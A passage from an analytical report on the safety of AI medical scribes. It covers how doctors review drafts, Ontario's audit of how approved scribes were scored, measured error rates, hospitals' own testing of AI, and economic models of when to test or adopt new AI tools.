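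A hospital could also have a second AI compare each note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues, who run such a checker, tested eight simple designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information. When the error was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

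A missing fact leaves nothing in the note for the checker to examine. The researchers therefore had the AI list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two versions flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. In the worked example, it would raise about one false alarm a day, which a doctor could probably tolerate. But most omissions would still go unflagged, so the doctor would have to keep looking for them.

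Telling doctors how often their scribe makes mistakes might also help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a reviewer who overestimates the drafter's accuracy checks less and misses more errors. It also suggests a rule for when review is unnecessary. For example, to support a claim that fewer than 1% of drafts of a given kind are wrong, a reviewer would need to audit about 300 of them and find no errors. A scribe with errors in a quarter of its notes falls far short of that standard.

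### From a short task to a full clinic day

These experiments differ from clinical practice in ways that could make the results look better or worse. Participants in the mammogram and Pakistan studies faced wrong advice in 30% to 50% of the relevant cases. If serious errors are rarer in practice, doctors may become less alert and miss more of them. *Counting the Bandages* notes that planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. On the other hand, a doctor reviewing a scribe's note was present at the visit and may remember what the patient said. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who were unpaid and had no clinical information about the patients, may have been less diligent than they are at work.

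A countdown is also a poor imitation of workload. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a clock on each one. A doctor may have as long as necessary for any single note but still face 20 of them at the end of the day, after several interruptions, when the first patient's visit is hard to remember. A 20-minute experiment can't reproduce the fatigue of such a day.

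The evidence for the argument's fourth step is therefore incomplete. Time pressure probably makes people rely more on AI, and in one experiment with the public it made them accept more bad advice. The experiment with medical professionals was too small to show whether they do the same, and neither experiment tested how well people review clinical notes.

A decisive experiment would randomly assign doctors to light or heavy clinics, where actors would play the patients and the AI's drafts would contain known errors. It would vary how often errors occurred, whether they were additions or omissions, and whether doctors reviewed each note immediately or in the evening. Some doctors at each workload would write their own notes, to show how many mistakes busy doctors make without AI. Each doctor should have only one workload, because the people in Swaroop's first experiment carried their hurried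 habits into the shifts without timers.

Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Researchers would need about 350 planted errors at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%. If one note in ten contained an error, that would require 3,500 notes, or 175 days of work by doctors who write 20 notes a day. The true number would be higher because some doctors are consistently better at checking than others.

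Researchers could randomly assign some doctors in ordinary clinics protected time to review their notes, then have independent clinicians compare the signed notes with recordings of the visits. This would avoid planting errors in real patients' records, which would be dangerous.

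## Audits of how institutions vet AI tools

Doctors can miss many errors in AI drafts, so it matters whether anyone tested the software properly before doctors relied on it. Institutions rarely publish enough detail about their testing for outsiders to judge it. Ontario is an exception, because a provincial agency vetted AI scribes for the whole health sector and the province's auditor then examined how the agency had scored them.

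### How Ontario scored AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy an AI scribe. The agency consulted the health ministry and two provincial health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health. Clinicians could still buy from vendors not on the list.

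In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second stage, evaluators scored the vendors that had done so. A vendor needed 371 of 530 points (70%) for approval.

| Second-stage criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
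| Privacy and legal controls, except bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, including price and training | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Domestic presence included local partnerships, ownership and the location of the company's headquarters, and it carried eight times as many points as accuracy. A vendor with no presence in Ontario could get at most 371 points, so it would have failed if it lost one point on anything else.

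No criterion had a minimum score. A vendor with zero for security, accuracy and bias controls could still get up to 530 − 93 − 20 − 10 = 407 points and pass, but only by doing exceptionally well on everything else. The average approved vendor got 332 of those 407 points, so it would have failed with three zeros. More realistically, a zero for accuracy alone, instead of 12, would have left it with 393 points, which was still enough to pass.

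Supply Ontario told the auditors that the weights were appropriate when combined with the mandatory requirements of the first stage. But vendors only had to declare that they met those requirements. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 supplied no external security audit or certificate, and five supplied no assessments of privacy risks and security threats. Evaluators also relied on vendors' statements that they kept patients' data in Canada. Vendors had to describe their controls against bias, such as worse transcription of people with certain accents, but did not have to provide test results.

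In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, two doctors who use scribes and study health technology call this reliance on vendors' claims the audit's most important finding. Ontario doctors had been assured that the approved scribes met provincial requirements, so they had less reason to investigate the products themselves. The two doctors add that the Investigative Journalism Foundation caught one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

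### The test with two recordings

To score accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their scribes and sent back the notes, which medical professionals assessed. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, all 20 approved products made at least one kind of error.

Nine products invented content, including a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned, and a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes, and six of those missed them in both.

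A doctor can't learn from these figures how often a scribe makes mistakes in ordinary use. All the vendors worked from the same recordings, so one indistinct drug name could account for all 12 drug errors. But the vendors produced the notes on their own premises, with no evaluator watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. A live demonstration would have prevented this. Vendors also had a chance to prepare for the exact questions, as they did in the certification of EHRs.

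The test took place before doctors could buy a scribe through the scheme, as supporters of early evaluation recommend. Evaluators recorded serious errors, but the products won approval anyway. Early testing protects patients only if the buyer decides in advance which results will rule a product out.

### The replies from the province and from doctors

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, stressed that the errors occurred while the province was reviewing the scribes. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors," he told reporters, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The errors did occur in a test, but doctors could then buy the products that made them. The auditors did not check notes from real appointments, so their findings can't show whether the same errors reached patients' records.

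Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give more weight to accuracy, security and bias, but agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases to emphasize security and privacy. In its reply, it did not say whether accuracy would also have a minimum. It also promised to require bias test results and to consider live demonstrations.

Doctors mostly defended the scribes. In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Henry Li, an Edmonton emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, objected that the tests dated from 2024 and that the models had improved a great deal since. He also pointed out that doctors are still responsible for checking each note, as they were with dictation. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared the scribe's draft to a medical student's note.

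Their strongest point is that Supply Ontario tested drafts, whereas patients' care depends on the notes doctors sign. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, gave Glauser two examples of errors he had corrected. His scribe wrote that a patient from Iran came from Iraq, and that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink. But a doctor can only list the errors he noticed, and the doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed most of the planted errors.

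Ontario's approved scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had read a note. The auditors want vendors to add this step, and Supply Ontario has agreed to find out whether it is feasible. The University of California, San Francisco, also has no such technical check, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). A confirmation button would clarify who was responsible, but it might not improve how well doctors check notes, just as attestation did not clearly improve patients' problem and medication lists in the EHR.

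### How often scribes make errors

A hospital can measure errors much better than Ontario did, with little extra work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. On a form for each draft, they answered four questions about omissions, invented content, misplaced content and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

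About a third of the drafts had some problem. Omissions were the most common, in 18% of drafts, followed by invented content in 11.5% and misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the doctor thought an error posed a serious or imminent risk. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin.

With a sample of this size, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be about 3% to 8%. It could also be higher because the doctors had volunteered for the pilot and judged notes from their own visits, usually a few hours later, without comparing them with a recording. A doctor who had forgotten part of the conversation would not have noticed that it was missing from the note.

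The result shows that two recordings are too few to establish that a scribe is safe, though they may be enough to reject a bad one. If 5.3% of a scribe's drafts contain a serious error, two drafts picked at random have a 90% chance of containing none. An evaluator would need about 55 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious error.

Taylor and colleagues also measured how much doctors changed the drafts. In the 960 notes with data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Leaving a note unedited isn't necessarily careless, since two-thirds of the assessed drafts had nothing wrong with them. To tell whether it was, researchers would have to check whether the unedited notes were the accurate ones.

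Other studies give very different error rates. Kuhn cites one in which 70% of drafts had at least one error, and another in which scribes omitted or misstated an average of 26.3% of the key clinical facts. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found omissions in all of them, but rated every product's medical notes "good" or "excellent". Much of the variation must come from what each team counted as an error and how thoroughly it checked.

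Evidence from after 2024 still includes plenty of errors, though Li may be right that scribes have improved since then. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British GPs in August 2025, and 32% of the 141 who used a scribe said they saw errors often or always. Of all the scribe users, 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. More than half of the users still thought the scribe's notes were better than their standard notes.

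The Ontario audit lacks that comparison with human notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* includes a small one, using 18 outpatient appointments that had both a clinician's note and an AI note. Out of five, the AI notes scored 4.67 for accuracy and 4.56 for thoroughness, while the clinicians' notes scored 4.83 and 3.94. These clinicians left out more than the AI scribes did, even though omissions may be the scribes' most common error. Eighteen pairs are too few to establish which notes are better, and the 0.16-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

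### How many American hospitals test AI themselves

The pilot at Davis was at a large university hospital with its own AI oversight committee. The US government helps fund a yearly survey to find out what ordinary hospitals do. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers about predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used it. The survey asked those hospitals how many of their models they had evaluated with data from their own hospital or health system.

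| Type of evaluation, 2024 | Hospitals that did it for at least a few models | For all or most models | Independent hospitals, all or most | Hospitals in a larger system, all or most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | 38% | 62% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias from a separate study of hospitals' local testing. Those figures probably exclude hospitals that had tested only some of their models, since they are so close to the 2023 figures for "all or most."

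Independent hospitals did not improve. Their rate of testing for accuracy was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, while the rate for hospitals in larger systems rose from 66% to 76%. Healthcare Dive also reports that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test locally. Money and staff therefore seem to affect whether hospitals test, although independent hospitals were much less likely than those in larger systems to use predictive AI at all (37% compared with 86%).

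The survey probably overstates how well hospitals test their models. Only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024, usually through the chief information officer, who has some reason to make the hospital look good. Few respondents reported no testing, but 15% did not know whether anyone had checked the models' accuracy. For accuracy and bias, any evaluation counted, however brief, and the survey did not record whether it took place before or after the model entered use.

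A hospital could also answer yes if another hospital in its system had done the work. A test at one hospital may not hold for another, since even hospitals with the same EHR and drug rules got very different scores on the simulated-patient test.

The survey questions covered predictive AI, but scribes and chatbots are generative AI. The title of *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* indicates that generative AI had become the more common kind in American hospitals by October 2026. Generative AI is harder to test in some ways. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but someone has to check a scribe's note against the conversation. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians judged a scribe's safety by checking a random sample of their own notes. The researchers say independent validation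 is difficult because vendors keep the workings of their models secret. But an evaluator can compare a scribe's notes with recordings without knowing how the scribe works, as Ontario's evaluators did.

### Civil servants and the approved chatbot

The Auditor General of Ontario also used computer logs to examine how civil servants used AI. Since October 2024, all staff had had access to Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website the government had approved. From late April to mid-August 2025, Copilot Chat accounted for about 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI websites, and unapproved sites accounted for the other 94%.

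Offering an approved tool is not enough to make people use it. These staff had a free chatbot that did much the same things as the others, but most of their use still went to other products. The auditors did not ask why. The staff may have preferred the other products, already had accounts with them, or not known about the difference. Only 3% of the 55,000 staff had taken the government's optional course on responsible use of AI.

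The 94% is a share of use, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. About 12,000 staff, or 22%, visited at least one AI website in the period. The auditors could not see what people typed, and some of the sites were unrelated to work.

The auditors report that 244 of the roughly 400 AI websites that staff visited were unsafe or unsecured. That judgement relies on scores from security software made by Microsoft, which also makes the approved chatbot. The scores may be fair, but an independent rating would be more convincing.

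After the audit, the ministry blocked high-risk AI sites and held more training sessions. The ministry says Copilot Chat now has about 23,000 users a month, which would be about 40% of staff. The auditors have not verified this figure, and it doesn't show whether people stopped using the other sites. If the increase is real, promotion, training and blocking may increase use of Copilot Chat where simply offering it did not, but it is unclear which of them worked.

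The auditors did not measure workload, so the logs can't be used to tell whether the staff who used unapproved sites were overloaded. Most of these civil servants also do not treat patients. For clinicians, the closest comparison is the uptake of AI scribes, where most doctors tried the approved product within weeks. An approved scribe connected to the EHR is more convenient than a free website, whereas Copilot Chat had to compete with very similar products.

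Approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested a tool for the way people use it. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, examined two general chatbots approved for the department's staff. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that clinicians used them for patients' documentation, although neither was designed for clinical use. The department did not centrally evaluate what staff typed or what the chatbots answered. A clinician who uses only approved chatbots may therefore be relying on answers that nobody has checked for clinical safety.

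### A recorded meeting in 2024

*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes how one Ontario hospital learned about an unapproved tool by accident. On 23 September 2024, the transcription tool Otter.ai joined and recorded a virtual meeting that the hospital's liver specialists held about their patients. It then automatically emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people on the invitation list.

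The account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting invitation, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed him from the list. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device more than a year later, the tool found the meeting in his personal calendar. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

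The hospital asked all 65 recipients to delete the email. Fifty-three replied that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 seem to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have made the request itself.

This was unapproved use, but workload does not seem to have played a part. The former doctor wasn't at the meeting and may not have known that the tool would join it. Testing products before purchase would not have prevented the breach, because the hospital never bought the tool. The hospital later blocked AI scribe websites on its own network, but that probably would not have helped either, because the doctor had installed the tool on a personal device and no longer worked there. The commissioner's office recommended a simpler safeguard, a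 virtual lobby in which the host must admit each participant.

The hospital found out because the tool emailed the transcript to everyone. If it had emailed only the account holder, the staff might never have known.

### What remains unknown about harm to patients

None of these investigations measured how many patients came to harm. Ontario's auditors examined documents and simulated consultations. The Davis doctors rated the harm that uncorrected errors could cause, but did not track what happened to the patients.

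Researchers at the University of Edinburgh searched the literature for evidence of wider risks and published their review in September 2026. They screened 1,333 search results and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies, according to Medical Economics. The university's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* warns that scribes miss facial expressions and gestures, and that patients may not mention drug use or domestic abuse when they know software is recording them. Some clinicians have reported not recognising their own notes, or not remembering the patient at the next visit.

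These concerns are reasonable, but the reviewers acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate scribes, treats similar concerns as hypotheses to test. Research is also slower than adoption. In August 2025, 14% of the British GPs surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe. In a different survey, published in 2026, the figure was 40%.

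This gap in knowledge matters because AI scribes are so widely used. *Scaling Up* (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026) reports that Canada's national programme, which gave clinicians free licences for a year, had more than 6,000 registrations within two days and more than 10,000 within two weeks. Unlike Supply Ontario, the programme watched vendors demonstrate their products live. Its scribes now cover about 1.2 million appointments a month. If they made serious errors as often as the one at Davis, about 64,000 drafts a month would contain a serious error. Doctors would miss 6,400 of these if they caught 90%, and about 45,000 if they caught 30%. Even so, very few patients might be injured if later doctors noticed the mistakes or the mistakes didn't affect treatment.

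Incident reports can't show how many patients AI scribes have injured. *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international incident database, covers the Ontario audit itself, so the number of entries isn't a count of injured patients. More audits could produce more entries even if scribes were getting safer. A lack of reports doesn't show that scribes are safe, either. VA OIG found that the veterans' health service had no formal process for reporting and tracking risks from generative AI, so staff could have seen many errors that were never recorded.

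Harm from a wrong note may also appear years later, in a different hospital. If a doctor there withholds a drug because an AI scribe recorded an allergy the patient never had, the doctor has no reason to report an AI incident unless the record shows that software drafted the note.

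## Economic models of when to test and when to adopt

Nobody knows how many patients AI scribes have harmed, so hospitals and regulators must choose between waiting for better evidence and using the tools while watching for problems. Since 2023, economists have built several mathematical models of this choice for AI in general. Slow adoption is best in some models, early adoption in others, and a small test followed by a decision in still others. None of the models includes overloaded workers, but adding them is fairly simple.

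### Waiting while evidence accumulates

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting such technologies slowly. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be very harmful, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back. Their 2023 working paper gives the example of schools, where it may be impossible to remove ChatGPT once pupils rely on it, even if it harms learning.

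In this model people learn simply by waiting. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, no matter how many sectors use the technology. Leaving out a term for how well the technology suits each sector, a sector should switch when

N − O > p × a × k × [O ÷ (r − g) + (h − 1) × N ÷ (r − G)]

The left side is this year's gain, the new technology's output (N) minus the old one's (O). The right side is the expected loss, which multiplies the chance that the technology is harmful (p), the yearly rate at which the harm would then appear (a), and the chance that the sector would be stuck with it (k) by the term in brackets. That term is what a stuck sector permanently loses, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's continuing output. The damage is h times the new technology's output, r is the discount rate,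 and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

Sectors where the damage would be smallest should switch first, and the rest should follow as p falls and N's lead grows. If every sector could always go back, k would be zero and so would the right side. Each sector should then switch as soon as the new technology produced more, so this model's case for delay depends entirely on irreversibility.

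Surprisingly, faster improvement in a technology can call for slower adoption. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful and assume that the harm would take 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors would then be stuck with the technology, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. With these figures, the formula gives the following adoption paths.

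| Years since the start | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology is slightly ahead at first because it produces more, but then falls far behind. It falls behind because damage grows with the technology's power. A permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year is worth about $71 today, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits grow faster too, but so much of their value lies in the distant future that a few years' delay loses little of it.

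The published article limits this result to damage that is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. AI scribes may not fit that description, since a better scribe should make fewer errors. But doctors may check a better scribe less and use it for more of their work. Hospitals also can't rely on the timescales, because Acemoglu and Lensman based the 20% partly on a survey about existential risk from AI.

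Private firms adopt new technology too early in this model because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. A tax could correct this by charging each sector for the expected damage to everyone else, but the right tax differs between sectors and the government may not know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes high-risk sectors wait until a set date. A health system could similarly let AI draft appointment letters years before letting it suggest drug doses.

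They acknowledge that early adoption might also help people learn about the harm, which their model leaves out.

### Learning only from use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes that assumption and often reaches the opposite recommendation. If people can discover harm only by using AI, they learn nothing about it by waiting.

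A January 2024 draft by Gans sets out the model in two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period. With probability p it also does damage d, which is larger than b, so nobody should use an AI known to be harmful. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of people using it.

Suppose people can stop whenever they like. If everyone adopts at once and stops if the AI proves harmful, the expected payoff is

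b − p × d + v × (1 − p) × b

where v is the weight given to the second period. This is positive when p is below (1 + v) × b ÷ (d + v × b). (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff implies a plus.)

If b = 1, d = 4 and v = 0.9, adoption without learning is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to 39%. At a 35% chance of harm, adopters should expect to lose 0.4 in the first period but gain 0.585 in the second, because they would continue only if the AI were safe.

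If people can't stop using a technology once they adopt it, it is often best for only some of them to adopt at first. With the same figures, 69% of people should adopt in the first period if the chance of harm is 20%, compared with everyone if there were nothing to learn. At a 27% chance of harm, about 45% should adopt, compared with nobody if there were nothing to learn. So irreversibility makes optimists more cautious, while the chance to learn makes moderate pessimists willing to experiment.

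Gans compares this with "lab learning", his term for discovering harm without anyone using the technology, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm even before learning anything.

| How people learn about harm | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt sooner | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt sooner |
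| Without use | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

The table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. The "no change" result matters for AI scribes because it means that people should use a tool while testers are still evaluating it, if its expected benefit already exceeds its expected harm and they can easily drop it. Waiting would forgo the expected net benefit without making the test more informative.

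Gans notes that testing away from real use works best when the product behaves the same way in both settings. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as they might with a new social media algorithm. Both conditions apply to AI scribes. An evaluator can use recordings to count the errors in drafts, but not to learn how carefully a tired doctor will check them.

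The model also assumes that harm shows up when people use the tool. Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans treats an absence of reported harm as evidence that the tool is safe. That is reasonable only if someone would notice the harm, which is doubtful for errors in patients' notes. In the example with a 35% chance of harm, early adoption is worthwhile only if a period of full use would expose a harmful tool at least 80% of the time. If hospitals' monitoring of scribes falls short of that rate, learning from use doesn't justify early adoption, at least with these figures.

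*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) argues for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. It opposes a pause but does not recommend unrestricted adoption. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models businesses that can deploy AI, pilot it on a small scale or wait. A business has more reason to deploy now if it learns mostly from full production, and more reason to proceed in stages if a pilot can teach it the same things.

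### A small test, then a decision

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that a test on a limited number of users can reveal a lot. In their model, one developer can release an AI product to everyone or try it on some users first. In a second period, the developer can continue or withdraw the product.

The developer and society have different thresholds for release because the harm spreads beyond the user. Let u be the product's value to a user minus any expected harm to that user, and e the expected harm that each use does to each household. Society should allow immediate release if u is at least (N + c) × e, where N is the number of households and c is the developer's exposure to the harm relative to one household's. Without regulation, the developer releases the product if u is at least c × e.

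Suppose there are 1,000 households, the product is worth $100 to each user, and the developer is as exposed as one household. Society should require a test once e exceeds about 10 cents, but the developer will release the product without testing until e reaches $100.

A larger test is more likely to produce useful information, but each extra user adds less than the one before. The right size depends on how the future value of the information compares with the expected harm of exposing one more person now. The chance of learning something is (m ÷ M)^α, where m is the number of test users, M is the number needed to be certain, and α is below 1. If M is 1,000 and α is one half, 250 users give a 50% chance. In Gans's model, by contrast, a quarter of the population gives only a 25% chance of discovering harm.

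Guerreiro and colleagues then compare ways to make developers act in society's interest. Making developers pay for harm after it happens works if they judge the risk as society does, but optimistic developers will expect to pay little and release too much. A tax in advance could correct for their optimism only if the regulator knew what they believed, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

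A required test avoids this problem. The regulator limits the number of users in the first period, then approves or withdraws the product based on the results, without needing to know what the developer believes. This gives the best possible outcome in the 2026 model, but that model treats the product as fixed. In an earlier version, revised in 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues also let the developer choose how innovative to be. They found that developers might build riskier products than society would want even when a regulator controlled testing and release.

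Their treatment of irreversible release is less convincing. They model it by giving the second period no weight, so testing has no value and the regulator either allows or forbids the product. But even if the first users can never stop, their experience can help everyone else decide whether to start, as in Gans's model.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time, and assume that use can never be scaled back. They recommend a cap on how far a technology can spread in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence arrives. If the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much it cares about harm to others, no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee. The cap limits a reckless firm but still lets a firm with private reasons for caution go more slowly.

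A health system could apply such a cap to an approved scribe by releasing more licences after each audit, but not to a chatbot that doctors use on their own phones.

### Paying for harm afterwards

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) argues for liability, which means charging those responsible after harm occurs. In its model, either of two competing technologies may be harmful, and people learn about harm only from use. Gans compares four policies: a ban on further research, a ban on adoption, a tax on adoption, and liability. Liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as the adoption ban, and the research ban does worst.

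The ranking depends on what regulators can do before they have proof. Gans assumes that they can tax or ban only a technology already known to be harmful. Users may then switch to a rival that is untaxed only because nobody knows whether it is safe. Liability makes users weigh the possible harm of both technologies. If an audit finds dangerous errors in one scribe and a hospital bans it, doctors might switch to another that no one has audited, and the ban would give them no reason to worry about that scribe's errors.

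A ban also removes the incentive to improve a harmful technology to the point where its benefits outweigh its harm. This argument works only when the harm is moderate. Gans accepts that a ban becomes more attractive when no likely improvement would outweigh the harm.

Gans disagrees with Guerreiro and colleagues about liability partly because Gans's model assumes that everyone has the same view of the risk. If developers are more optimistic than regulators, the threat of paying damages later will deter them too little.

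Caps on liability weaken the threat further. Suppose a developer earns $50 from each user, and the product has a 2% chance of doing $5,000 of harm per user. The expected harm is $100, so a developer who had to pay for all of it would not release the product. If its liability is capped at the $50 it earned, its expected payment is only $1. Gans finds that even capped liability does at least as well as a tax, but the tax in that comparison applies only after someone has found harm. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) studies how to get a firm to learn enough before launching a product when its liability is capped and it pays only if damage occurs.

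Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to its source, and Gans calls the assumption that regulators could impose liability relatively optimistic. With AI scribes, the patient may never learn that software wrote the false statement, and responsibility falls on the doctor who signed the note. Liability might then make the doctor more careful, but it would put little pressure on the vendor that built the scribe or the hospital that set the doctor's schedule.

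### Three quantities behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from what they assume about three quantities, and all three vary between medical tools.

The first is how much a test can reveal before a tool enters ordinary use. A short pilot can reveal an AI scribe's serious errors, but a single hospital may need years of monitoring to detect a small rise in deaths.

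Gans points out that any policy of delay is useful only if someone uses the time to learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) goes further by treating the productivity of safety research as unknown, so a regulator can't be sure how much a pause will achieve.

The second quantity is reversibility, or how fully people can undo a decision to adopt. It depends at least on whether they can stop using the tool and whether stopping undoes the harm. A hospital can rarely afford to replace its EHR, while a clinic can let a one-year scribe licence expire. But a scribe is less reversible than its contract suggests, because its errors stay in patients' records after the licence ends, and doctors may resist giving up the tool, as some in the Wisconsin trial said they would.

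The third is how much of the harm falls on people other than the adopter. If doctors bore all the harm from their tools and judged the risk correctly, they would have good reason to wait whenever waiting was best for everyone. In practice, patients bear most of the harm, while doctors gain free time in the evening.

For EHRs, all three quantities favoured testing before purchase. For AI scribes, reversibility makes the answer less clear.

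### Adding workload: an illustration

The effect of workload depends on the third quantity. A worker will adopt a tool when

relief > s × H

where H is the expected harm and s is the share of it that falls on the worker. Workload raises the relief.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning. A new tool has a 25% chance of having a serious flaw. A flawed tool causes $480 of harm a week for each clinician who uses it, so the expected harm is $120 a week, of which the clinician bears 10%, or $12. The tool saves no time at launch, but each month it improves enough to save clinicians another 1% of their paperwork time. They value an hour saved at $60.

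| | 10 hours of paperwork a week | 20 hours of paperwork a week |
|---|---|---|
| Relief reaches the clinician's own share of expected harm ($12) | Month 2 | Month 1 |
| Relief reaches the whole expected harm ($120) | Month 20 | Month 10 |
| Weekly relief lost by waiting in month 6, if the tool is sound | $36 | $72 |

Doubling the workload halves both the time before a clinician starts using the untested tool and the time before untested use is worthwhile for clinicians and patients together. It also doubles what a clinician loses by waiting for a sound tool. The overloaded clinician starts 9 months too early, compared with 18 months for the other clinician. Early adoption by overloaded workers therefore does not by itself show that they have the worst judgement about the tool.

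If a test takes a year from launch, the clinician with 10 hours of paperwork should wait for the result. The one with 20 hours should wait only until month 10, because after that the expected relief outweighs the expected harm. Managers who want overloaded staff to wait therefore need faster tests.

This changes if overload also makes clinicians miss more of the tool's errors. If overload doubles the expected harm to $240 a week, untested use by the overloaded clinician becomes worthwhile only in month 20, the same as for the other clinician. But if overloaded clinicians don't realise that they are missing more errors, they will still start in month 1. Whether overload justifies a longer or shorter wait could therefore depend on how workload affects checking, and the evidence on that is incomplete.

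Liability can delay adoption in this example, but less so when clinicians underestimate the chance of a flaw. If clinicians bore half of the expected harm instead of a tenth, those with 20 hours of paperwork would adopt in month 5. If they also thought a flaw was only half as likely as it was, they would adopt halfway through month 3.

### What a late test result is worth

Now suppose there are 1,000 clinicians with 20 hours of paperwork each. They hear about the tool at different times, so they don't all start in month 1. In month 6, a perfect test shows whether the tool has the flaw. Without the test, all 1,000 would use it for the following year.

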